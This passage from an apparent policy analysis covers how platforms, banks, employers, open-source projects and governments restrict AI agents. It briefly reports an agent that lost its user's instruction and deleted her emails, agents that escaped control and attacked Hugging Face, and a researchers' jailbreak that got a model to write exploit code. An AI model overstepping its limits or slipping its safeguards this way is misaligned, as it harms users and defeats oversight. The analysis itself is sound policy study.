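The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity in August 2026, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site. On this view, Comet is the user's tool, like any other browser, and her access is authorised because Amazon gave her an account, even though it has refused Perplexity access.

The ruling doesn't give agents a right to use Amazon's site, so Amazon may still block them by technical means and close the accounts of customers who use them. The court was reviewing a preliminary order, so the case could still turn out differently after a trial.

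It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to agents built differently. Comet connects to Amazon from the customer's own computer, but many agents log in from their supplier's servers. A platform could argue that these suppliers, like Power Ventures, access the site themselves. The reasoning also fits some requests better than others. A shopper who tells an agent to buy a particular kettle is plainly using Amazon. If she tells it to keep the house supplied and it places forty orders over a year, the agent has decided on almost every visit, and each is harder to describe as hers.

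Like the banks' new terms, the court's reasoning treats the agent's actions as the user's. This protects the agent's supplier from Amazon in the court case, and the bank from its customers under Wells Fargo's terms. Neither result puts much pressure on the company that built the agent, even though that company is best able to make it safer.

### The legal routes still open to platforms

Platforms have other claims, and each has a practical weakness.

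| Route | Against whom | What the platform must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The user, or a supplier that accepted the site's terms | The terms forbid agents and the defendant agreed to them | Few shops want to sue their customers, and the damages are small |
| Interference with contract | The supplier | The supplier knew of the terms, led users to break them and caused a loss | An agent's purchase is still a sale |
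| Trespass to a computer system | The supplier | In California, the agent harmed the working of the system | One agent shopping for one person hardly burdens a large website |
| Anti-hacking law | A supplier whose own servers log in | The supplier itself accesses the site after a refusal | The Perplexity ruling invites suppliers to argue that the user does |

A contract claim is the most straightforward, because a shop can explicitly ban agents in its terms. But it works best against the customer, whom the shop least wants to sue. Closing the customer's account requires no lawsuit, but it loses the shop a customer, and the shop has to be confident that she used an agent. On the figures above, a bank that relied on its detector alone would usually be wrong.

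A lawsuit also needs a defendant. Amazon knew whom to sue because Perplexity is a company with a product and an address. Amazon could do little against a free program that thousands of people have downloaded and run themselves.

### Agents that identify themselves

A platform can avoid much of the detection problem by giving agents a reason to identify themselves, which they usually do with a digital signature. The agent's supplier creates two matching numbers, called keys, then publishes one and keeps the other secret. Software uses the secret key to add a code to each message the agent sends to a website, and the site checks the code against the published key. If they match, the message came from someone who holds the secret key, and nobody altered it on the way. The site can then admit, limit or refuse the agent, and the site's operator knows which company to call if something goes wrong.

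If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had signed their requests, the company could have seen whose they were. But an agent that has escaped its developer's control, or that belongs to a criminal, has no reason to sign. A signature also doesn't show that the customer wanted a purchase or that the agent understood her correctly.

When some agents identify themselves, the rest also become harder to find, as the last row of the detection table shows. If four in five agents declare themselves, the detector has only 2,000 others to look for among the same ten million logins, and 98% of its flags are wrong. The bank is still better off because it can identify the other 8,000 without guessing, but the undeclared agents will include most of those it has reason to fear.

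Meta is developing a standard of this kind, called Poppy, with Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service. It covers how a personal agent identifies itself to a company, gets its user's permission and carries out a task, "from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage", in Sierra's words. Beliūnas reports that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design it.

### Permission that a customer can take back

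An agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, for as long as the password works. With delegated access, the customer logs in at the bank herself and chooses what the agent may do, and the bank issues the agent a long random code called a token. A token might let the agent read balances and pay the electricity company up to $200 a month, and expire after 90 days. The agent never learns the password, and the customer can cancel the token without affecting anything else.

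The main advantage of those limits is that the bank's own computers enforce them. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to ask first, but a limit that the bank applies doesn't depend on the agent's memory. If an agent requests a $3,000 transfer with a token limited to $200, the bank refuses, even if the agent has forgotten its instructions or a stranger has added to them.

In August 2026 the bank Scalable Capital began letting customers in Germany connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. The assistants can analyse a portfolio and set up savings plans, but they can't make payments or withdraw money, and the customer has to approve every trade. A customer who approves a trade without reading it could still make a bad investment because of an assistant's error.

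Card companies are building similar limits into payments. Visa is putting its payment network into ChatGPT so that the chatbot can shop and pay on users' behalf, ABC News reported in June in *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026). In such schemes, a network can replace the card number with a substitute that works only for one agent or up to a set amount. Stripe, a payments company, gives an agent a single-use virtual card. Merchants complain that these cards are classed as commercial and cost more to accept, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

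These limits stop large mistakes better than small ones. A card capped at $300 prevents an agent from booking a $900 hotel room, but not from booking a $250 room for the wrong week. The limits also help only customers who accept them. If an official token allows much less than a password does, some people will keep sharing passwords, so a bank that wants customers to choose the safe option has to let agents do something useful with the token.

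### Security or protection from competition

Apart from security, banks have a lot of money at stake. According to Albu, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. An agent that looks for a better rate every morning threatens that income even if it never makes a mistake, as US lenders have told regulators. JPMorgan is also building its own tools, and Colliander (2026) notes in the Swedish report *Bankerna* that several large US banks tightened their terms while developing their own AI assistants.

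Amazon is in a similar position. It launched a shopping assistant called Rufus in 2024, and it earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertisements, mostly by promoting products to people searching its store. An outside agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle bypasses those advertisements.

The security concern is still real, because an agent with a bank login is an obvious target for prompt injection. Regulators, who have no stake in the banks' deposits but do worry about sudden outflows, have privately welcomed the restrictions. Criminals are using agents too. Hong cites a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, about a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. That is a good reason to improve defences but a weak reason to bar a customer's own assistant,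 because criminals would ignore a ban in the terms of service.

What the banks allow doesn't show whether security or income matters more to them. Read-only access stops an agent from moving money, which is both the most dangerous thing it can do and the most expensive for the bank. Bank of America's wish for human approval suggests a better test. Suppose an identified agent proposes to move $5,000 to the customer's own savings account at another bank, and the customer confirms it on her phone. Most of the security risk is gone, but the bank still loses the deposit, so a bank that refused the transfer would be protecting its income.

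US competition law rarely requires a company to deal with a rival, so a bank or shop can usually keep agents out legally for commercial reasons. The AI AGENT Act would require the large online platforms to admit registered agents.

Competition between banks may open access sooner than a law would. A bank that shuts out agents keeps its card payments and cheap deposits only while its customers have nowhere better to take them. In November, when JPMorgan began to block agents that shop with its customers' card numbers, agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi. JPMorgan earned no fee on purchases made with those cards. On 7 December, eight weeks after Dimon's warning about rogue agents, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) reported that the bank was negotiating with technology companies to let their agents pay with Chase cards.

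## Bans inside workplaces, state agencies and open-source projects

A bank can only guess whether a login comes from a customer or her agent, but it knows far more about its own staff because it owns their computers and decides what runs on them. Ministries and most other employers have the same control. The volunteers who run open-source projects don't own their contributors' computers, but they must approve any change to their software. Bans on agents generally hold best where the authority owns the machines or approves every contribution, and worst where a worker gains from using an agent and nobody checks, though several cases don't fit this pattern.

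### OpenClaw in Chinese state offices

In November 2025, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, the free AI agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. It runs on the user's computer, where it can read and write files, start programs and control the browser. It uses a language model over the internet to work out each step. Users can download "skills" that let it do more, such as operate household appliances. In March 2026, TechCentral described OpenClaw as one of the fastest-growing projects in the history of GitHub, the website where most open-source developers share code.

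In mid-March the security firm SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026). Hundreds of people queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, to have its engineers install OpenClaw. One Beijing programmer's installation service grew within weeks to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders. Tencent also released its own version for ordinary users, QClaw, which passed several million users within a week of testing, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026). SecurityScorecard's count is far lower than QClaw's user total, probably because an outside firm can detect only the copies that are visible from the internet. A regulator enforcing a general ban would have the same difficulty.

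In early March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg broke the story on 11 March (Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026)), and ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) carried the full report. The notices varied in strictness. Several organisations had to report existing installations to their superiors for checking and possible removal. Some employees of state banks and agencies could not install the agent even on personal phones that used the company's network. One person told Bloomberg that the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required staff to get approval first.

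These details come from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). But officials were saying similar things in public. Heise online's *AI bot hype in China* reports that China's cybersecurity emergency centre warned against uncritical use of OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and that the central bank warned about AI in finance. The government did not ban OpenClaw for everyone.

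At the same time, local governments in cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi announced subsidies of 2 to 10 million yuan (about $290,000 to $1.4 million) for startups and developers building on OpenClaw, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). (OpenClaw's logo is a lobster.) Some cities also offered free computing credits.

The two policies are fairly easy to reconcile, because the notices protected the state's own data while the subsidies went to private companies developing products. Each bank or agency could also police its own computers, so the authorities in Beijing didn't need help from local officials who were competing to attract AI startups. A general ban would have needed that help, and it would have hurt investors. Shares in MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer with an agent built on OpenClaw, had risen nearly 640% in the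 two months since its listing, and news of the notices alone erased that day's gains.

### How the craze ended

Public sources do not appear to show how many state employees obeyed the notices, whether anyone was disciplined, or whether the notices still apply. In May the central government adopted a national policy that encourages agents on certain conditions. By then many private users had stopped using OpenClaw.

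As early as April, people who had earned money installing OpenClaw were being paid to remove it and recover files it had deleted, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Cost and unreliability were two of the reasons. A Chinese blogger quoted by Global Voices estimated that a cheap model cost 30 to 80 yuan a month for almost no work, while serious work cost tens or even hundreds of yuan a day. According to 凤凰网, tasks often failed when a web page or document changed its format, and many users spent longer fixing the agent's routines than the job would have taken by hand.

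Worldwide, weekly downloads of OpenClaw peaked at more than 1.5 million in mid-March and had fallen back to their level before the craze by the end of August, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026). New GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks and measure interest rather than use, also fell by 98%, from about 5,900 a day in February and March to about 800 a week in late August. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, reports that the United States now has more copies running than China, and also blames the decline on the difficulty of installation and the cost of tokens. Tencent will close QClaw on 24 December.

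The ban explains little of this decline, because most of the people who gave up the agent were private users whom no notice covered. In terms of Becker's inequality, G had fallen to almost nothing, and a ban on something people no longer want needs no enforcement. People therefore had a strong incentive to break the notices for only a few weeks. Use also collapsed in Chinese homes, where nobody was monitoring it, which contradicts the simple expectation that people will use an agent wherever they are unobserved.

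Official warnings seem to have influenced which agent people chose. Global Voices reports that many users switched to Chinese versions, which they thought safer. Those versions complicate any ban that names a single product, because several, including QClaw, are built on OpenClaw. Bloomberg's sources spoke of "related apps", so the notices may have covered some of them. Other users have moved to a rival, Hermes Agent, which now gains about 9,000 stars a week. Tencent is moving QClaw's users to WorkBuddy, an agent for offices and small companies that works with Tencent's document and messaging software. State employers may soon have to decide whether to buy an agent, a different problem from keeping one out.

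### What an employer can see

An employer can ban agents without defining them by publishing a list of approved software and forbidding everything else. This avoids the trouble legislators have with degrees of autonomy. JPMorgan uses such a list, and in June 2026 it removed Anthropic's Claude for its Hong Kong staff because of licensing terms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*. Crosman (2026), in *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*, adds that Goldman Sachs had made a similar move in April. Neither bank was objecting to autonomy, but the same list would also keep out an agent.

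On a managed computer, one that the employer owns and administers, the IT department can enforce such a list by withholding permission to install software, recording every program that starts and sending all web traffic through a filter. The filter can also read encrypted traffic if the department has installed its own security certificate on the machine. OpenClaw is fairly easy to find under these conditions because it runs all day, starts other programs and sends a stream of requests to a model supplier, even while the employee is asleep.

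AI browsers, which have a built-in agent, are harder to monitor once installed. The agent works inside websites where the employee has already logged in, so the employer's systems record its clicks as the employee's, just as a bank's systems do with a customer's agent. Blocking the whole browser is simpler, and the research firm Gartner advised companies to do so in December 2025.

An employer can see much less of what happens on a personal phone. If the phone uses the office network, the employer can usually tell which services it contacts and how much data it sends, but not what the data contains. If the employee switches to mobile data, the employer sees nothing. This may be why some of the Chinese notices covered personal phones "using the company's network". A ban that extends to soldiers' relatives goes far beyond what the employer can monitor and depends almost entirely on the relatives'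 willingness to obey.

A workplace ban on agents should be easier to enforce than one on chatbots. A worker can photograph a confidential contract and ask a chatbot on her phone to summarise it, and her employer's computers will have no record of this. But an agent that sorts her work email needs access to her mailbox, which is on a server her employer controls. The employer can block an agent on her own laptop by refusing logins from any device it doesn't manage. That would also stop staff from reading work email on their own devices, which many employers won't accept.

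Blocking a website doesn't reliably stop people from using it. Gloucestershire Police, in England, dismissed an employee who had broken the force's rules on AI and used personal accounts to get round its blocked sites, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). The force failed to prevent the violation but still enforced its rules, because it detected the violation, identified the person responsible and punished them. We can't tell from one dismissal how many colleagues did the same thing unnoticed.

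People who work on the problem doubt that employers catch many of the staff who use banned AI tools. David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer, said an employer may have no evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones, and that it can be unclear whether they were using it for work or just to inform themselves. An employer that can't monitor personal phones will struggle to catch one user in four each year, the rate needed to deter the employee who gains $7,200 from a forbidden agent.

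### How many workers break the rules

Unsanctioned use means using AI tools at work against the employer's rules or without its knowledge. Survey estimates range from about 4% of workers to 76%, and most of the high figures come from companies that sell products to address the problem.

| Sponsor | People surveyed | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, a polling company | British workers | Using tools the employer frowns upon or has banned | 11% of those who use AI at work, or about 4% of all workers |
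| Deloitte, a consultancy | 25,000 UK workers | Having used a tool the employer has banned or would disapprove of | Almost 10% |
| Okta, which sells login security | Workers | Using tools the employer hasn't approved | 52% |
| PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures | Office professionals | Secretly using banned tools | About 66% |
| Resume Now, a careers website | 1,020 employees | Using AI tools they found themselves | 76% |

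Much of the spread comes from the wording. A tool can be unapproved without being banned, and in a company with no AI policy every tool is unapproved. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* found that 71% of those who use AI at work use tools that their employer neither requires nor prohibits. In Henley Business School's survey of 2,900 full-time UK workers, *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* (2026), 60% said that their employer had no AI guidelines or that they didn't know whether it had any. So most of the 52% in Okta's survey and the 76% in Resume Now's, both reported in Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026), may not have broken any rule.

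Wording doesn't explain PagerDuty's result, which is specifically about banned tools. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the figure at two-thirds of office workers. Office workers use AI more than shop assistants or nurses do, which explains some of the gap between 10% and 66%. The samples may also be small. *Australian office staff flout AI rules, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Australian part of the survey covered 250 people. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

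The Deloitte and YouGov figures are the best available, though Deloitte also earns money by advising companies on AI. The two are compatible, because Deloitte asked whether people had ever used such a tool and counted more AI users (63% of workers, against YouGov's one in three). Both rely on people admitting misconduct to a stranger, so the true rates are probably higher. A third of the British workers in an Ipsos poll said they didn't tell their bosses or senior colleagues that they used AI, according to HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’*. The July 2025 sample included 1,514 people in work (Ipsos, 2025). Those who kept quiet weren't necessarily breaking a rule, and about a quarter of the workers thought that colleagues would question their ability if they admitted using AI.

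Even if these figures were accurate, they wouldn't show how well workplace bans work, because they don't include how many workers are subject to one. If half of all British workers have an employer that bans or disapproves of some AI tool, Deloitte's result means that about one in five of those workers has used one anyway. If only one in eight has such an employer, about four in five have. Bans would be working tolerably well in the first case and hardly at all in the second. The surveys also don't count agents separately. Deloitte's account of its research (Williams, 2026, *South West Gen AI Survey 2026 Deloitte*) describes a study of generative AI in general, and most of what people admit to is probably pasting text into a chatbot.

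Cyberhaven, a data security firm, tracks how information moves inside hundreds of companies instead of surveying their employees. One in three employees at these companies used AI from a personal account, and nearly 40% of the exchanges with AI contained sensitive data, according to Claims Journal. Cyberhaven sells this kind of monitoring, and its customers are unlikely to be typical. But if the figures are even roughly right, they are evidence against the idea that owning the machines is enough to enforce a ban, since these employers had software that could see what staff were doing. Perhaps the employers hadn't forbidden personal accounts, or had noticed their use and allowed it because they also benefit from the time saved.

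Harish Peri of Okta argues that bans backfire because they push AI use out of sight. Okta sells products to companies that choose monitoring over bans, but he may be right about some workers. Even so, a ban backfires only if the hidden use does more harm than the prevented use would have done, and he measures neither. A better argument is that workers break rules when they have no permitted way to get the same benefit. Half of the AI users in Deloitte's survey had received no formal guidance or training. If an employer bans one tool but supplies another, workers who break the ban gain only the banned tool's advantage over the approved one, which may be small.

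### Open-source projects and the approval of every change

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose an improvement, called a pull request. A pull request has no effect until a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reviews and accepts it. This gives maintainers a power that most employers lack, because they can check every contribution before it takes effect. They also have a strong reason to use that power, since an agent can produce a plausible pull request in minutes and a volunteer may need an hour to find out that it is worthless.

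*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examines the AI policies of open-source projects. The researchers took the 2,000 active GitHub projects with the most stars, searched their contribution guidelines, dedicated policy files and instructions for coding agents, and removed false matches by hand. They found AI policies in 245 of the projects and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, for a total of 281. They divided the policies among themselves and classified each on six points, such as whether it permits AI-written code. To check their consistency, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements.

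Most of the 281 policies (83.3%) permit or encourage AI in code contributions, while 42 (14.9%) forbid it. Only 15 forbid AI in every kind of contribution, among them those of the programming language Zig and the video downloader yt-dlp. Policies that permit AI usually set conditions. Two-thirds of all the policies require a high level of human involvement, which typically means that the contributor must understand, test and be able to explain the code. Nearly half require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable. More policies forbid AI-written comments and discussion (27.8%) than forbid AI in code contributions.

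Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents remain "largely forbidden", but only 26 of the policies they studied, or about 9%, list a prohibition on autonomous agents among their countermeasures. The conclusion has more support if one also counts policies that require close human involvement, because an unsupervised agent can't comply with them. Several projects name OpenClaw in their policies. The maintainers of Starship, a tool for programmers, prohibit contributions through OpenClaw "or any other unsupervised autonomous agent operating in an automated loop". Because the ban isn't limited to OpenClaw, it still applies when users switch to Hermes Agent.

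The researchers counted 188 countermeasures against "AI slop", low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. Almost half (91) involve closing a bad pull request with little or no review, and another 39 involve banning the user. Among the rarer measures, six projects ask contributors to get approval before they submit anything substantial. Three limit how many pull requests a person may have open, and three have stopped accepting them from outsiders, which also shuts out honest newcomers. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, put offenders on a public list that other projects can use. In Becker's terms this raises F, since a ban from one project does little to punish an offender who can move to the next.

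Maintainers who must approve every contribution have complete control over what enters a project, but reviewing code doesn't reveal where it came from. NLnet Labs, which makes internet software, requires a human author for all code and documentation, but a contributor who submits good AI-written code under her own name will probably go undetected. The maintainers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, reject pull requests they suspect of undisclosed AI use, and they will sometimes suspect a person whose writing merely resembles AI output. Approving every contribution therefore lets maintainers enforce a ban on bad code much more reliably than a ban on AI-written code. Keeping out bad code may be enough for maintainers who mainly want to save time, but it doesn't help those who object to AI on principle or fear copyright claims.

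Autonomy is easier to spot than authorship, because an unattended agent tends to submit a lot, quickly, and at all hours. The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, permanently ban accounts for "bot-like behavior like automated mass pull requests", whether or not a human owns them. Because the ban is for observable behavior, they don't have to prove what caused it. At Vitest, a testing tool, maintainers label a suspicious pull request "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person responds. Contributors then have to show that a person is involved, and the maintainers do almost no extra work. This check will work less well once people let their agents write the reply.

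Four projects address the agents directly. The contribution guidelines of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, instruct any fully autonomous agent to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This relies on the same weakness that prompt injection exploits, so a developer who fixes it could also make the agent ignore the maintainers' instruction. Like the instruction that Yue's agent lost, it is only text, and the maintainers still need the power to refuse the agent's contributions.

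Nobody has measured how well any of this works. Hora and colleagues studied what the policies require, not whether contributors comply, and they leave open whether the countermeasures reduce slop without driving away legitimate contributors. Strict projects still face considerable pressure. The researchers cite estimates that nearly 30% of GitHub projects, and 76% of new ones, had adopted coding agents in early 2026.

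To see how policies change, the researchers also followed 92 dedicated AI policy files from the 10,000 most popular projects. The projects had created 84 of these files in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92. Only 31 revisions had a clear explanation. Most of these tightened quality controls, disclosure rules or human accountability, and three restricted the use of AI further.

The maintainers of NetBox, a tool companies use to document their computer networks, instead deleted a prohibition on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance to a file that coding agents read before they start work. They didn't give a reason in their note on the change. They may have found the ban impossible to enforce, or they may have wanted the help. Hora and colleagues expect other projects to move from prohibition to guidance as the tools improve, but their evidence for a trend is thin so far.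 The share of permissive policies was 78% in their earlier study and 83.3% in the later one, but the later sample is more than twice as large and includes different projects.

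## Stopping agents by ordering suppliers to switch them off

An employer or an open-source project can keep agents out of only its own systems. A government that wanted to stop agents everywhere could order their suppliers to switch them off. In June and July 2026, AI companies in the United States and China withdrew widely used products under government pressure, in one case within hours of receiving a letter.

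### Which companies a government could order to stop

The recruiter's email assistant depends on a chain of companies. She downloaded it from an app store. Its maker wrote the loop and the tools, but pays a frontier developer (one of the few companies that train the most capable models) each time the assistant uses the developer's model. The model runs on chips from Nvidia or a competitor, in a data centre that may belong to a cloud company such as Amazon. A government could intervene at any of these links, with different results.

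| Link | Who would receive the order | What would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers and manufacturers | New supply | Every chip already installed |
| Data centre | Cloud and hosting companies | Models running on their machines | Models running elsewhere |
| Model | The developer that hosts it | Every agent that relies on that model | Agents that can switch to another model |
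| Agent software | The company that sells it | The product and its updates | Copies of free software on users' machines |
| App store | The store's operator | New downloads | Installed apps and agents that run on a website |
| User | An employer or individual | That user's agent | Everyone else's |

A regulator's best target is usually a hosted model, which the supplier runs on its computers and can switch off. One order to the supplier affects every agent built on the model, including agents whose makers the regulator has never heard of.

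There are also few suppliers to watch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the others building frontier models. An official can check whether a supplier has obeyed by opening an account and sending a request. In the deterrence condition, p is then close to 1, so the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain. (This wouldn't reveal a supplier that kept using the model privately or sold it to a few discreet customers.)

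### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

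At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow flaw.

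The order shut off two models but probably stopped few agents for long. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could have moved their agents to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening.

The order probably did not make hackers' work much harder. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers can repeat the test. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require such a review.

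On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the letter.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the Amazon researchers' technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious flaws, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a broader commitment from the 26 June letter, to work with the government on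 "protocols and standards and releases". The letter did not explain what this meant.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited a provision on emerging technologies essential to national security and another on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

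A more basic problem is that a customer of a hosted model may not receive any technology. She gets answers to her prompts but never the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have it.

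The department's best reply is that access can leak technology through distillation, in which a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct the original program from object code, yet the export rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If that risk isn't enough to make sharing object code an export, the risk of distillation probably isn't enough to make access to a model one.

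None of this slowed compliance. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, while Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government. The controls ended a week after the suit. A supplier that loses sales every day has good reason to negotiate instead of waiting for a judge. But a government couldn't count on this if it ordered suppliers to withdraw their agents permanently, because they would then have much more to gain from suing.

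### From one letter to a licensing system

The letter also changed how OpenAI released its next model. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that let developers give the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

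In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had already made this case in August for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where he is a vice president. He argues that although no single step created a licence, the steps together let the administration decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them. This fits what happened to GPT-5.6, though one delay of less than two weeks shows little about what the government would do if a company refused.

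The system is hard to assess because it is secret. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but hadn't published it when Conner wrote on 13 October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but he warns that a president could use an unpublished system to help allies, for example by giving one party the newest model before an election. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Members of Congress had sought some of this disclosure within a week of the letter to Anthropic, asking who decided whether access could resume and by what criteria (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

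A few large companies will probably comply with an informal system of this kind as long as they want the government's goodwill. A company that refused would test whether the government has the legal power it assumes. Just Security, an online law journal, predicts that the courts will block any mandatory permit system that no statute authorizes.

### Doubao and Qwen

In China, companies withdrew AI products before the rules that prompted the withdrawals had taken effect. The government issued interim measures on humanlike AI services in April 2026, effective 15 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the measures cover services that imitate human personality and ways of communicating "to provide sustained emotional interaction". The concerns include addiction, leaks of private information and harm to mental health. Workplace assistants, customer service bots and tools for education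 or research are exempt unless they offer sustained emotional interaction.

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's largest chatbot apps, let users create their own "agents". In early July, Doubao told users that these agents would go offline on 15 July. Qwen scheduled its humanlike and user-made agents to shut down on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that users protested at losing their chat histories. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", but the timing leaves little doubt that the companion rules were the reason.

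Most of these products were characters with a fixed name and tone, such as a tutor or companion, rather than AI agents in the usual sense. The shutdowns are good evidence that large suppliers will remove a feature when a rule requires it, but weak evidence about a ban on agents that do paid work. The Chinese government left that kind of agent alone, and the suppliers kept their main chatbots.

ByteDance and Alibaba also had much more to lose than their companion characters were worth. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that every public AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and that the internet regulator can suspend or blacklist a provider. A company that defended its characters might have put its whole app at risk.

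Both withdrawals blocked more than the rule required. Anthropic cut off American citizens because it couldn't distinguish them from foreigners. The Chinese apps removed whole categories of user-made agents, probably including some harmless tutors and work assistants, because inspecting each one would have cost more than the feature earned. A supplier can switch a model off in minutes, but it may lack the information to do so only for the forbidden users or uses.

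### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would give the government a clearer power to order a shutdown. It covers a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices.

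At an assumed $2.50 an hour for an advanced chip, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 18,500 chips running for three months. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is almost 6 × 10^25, nearly six times the threshold in the Sanders superintelligence bill. The threshold would also rise over time. If the price of computing halved, $100 million would pay for twice as many operations, and some models the bill now covers would no longer qualify unless officials updated the definition. They must consider doing so every year.

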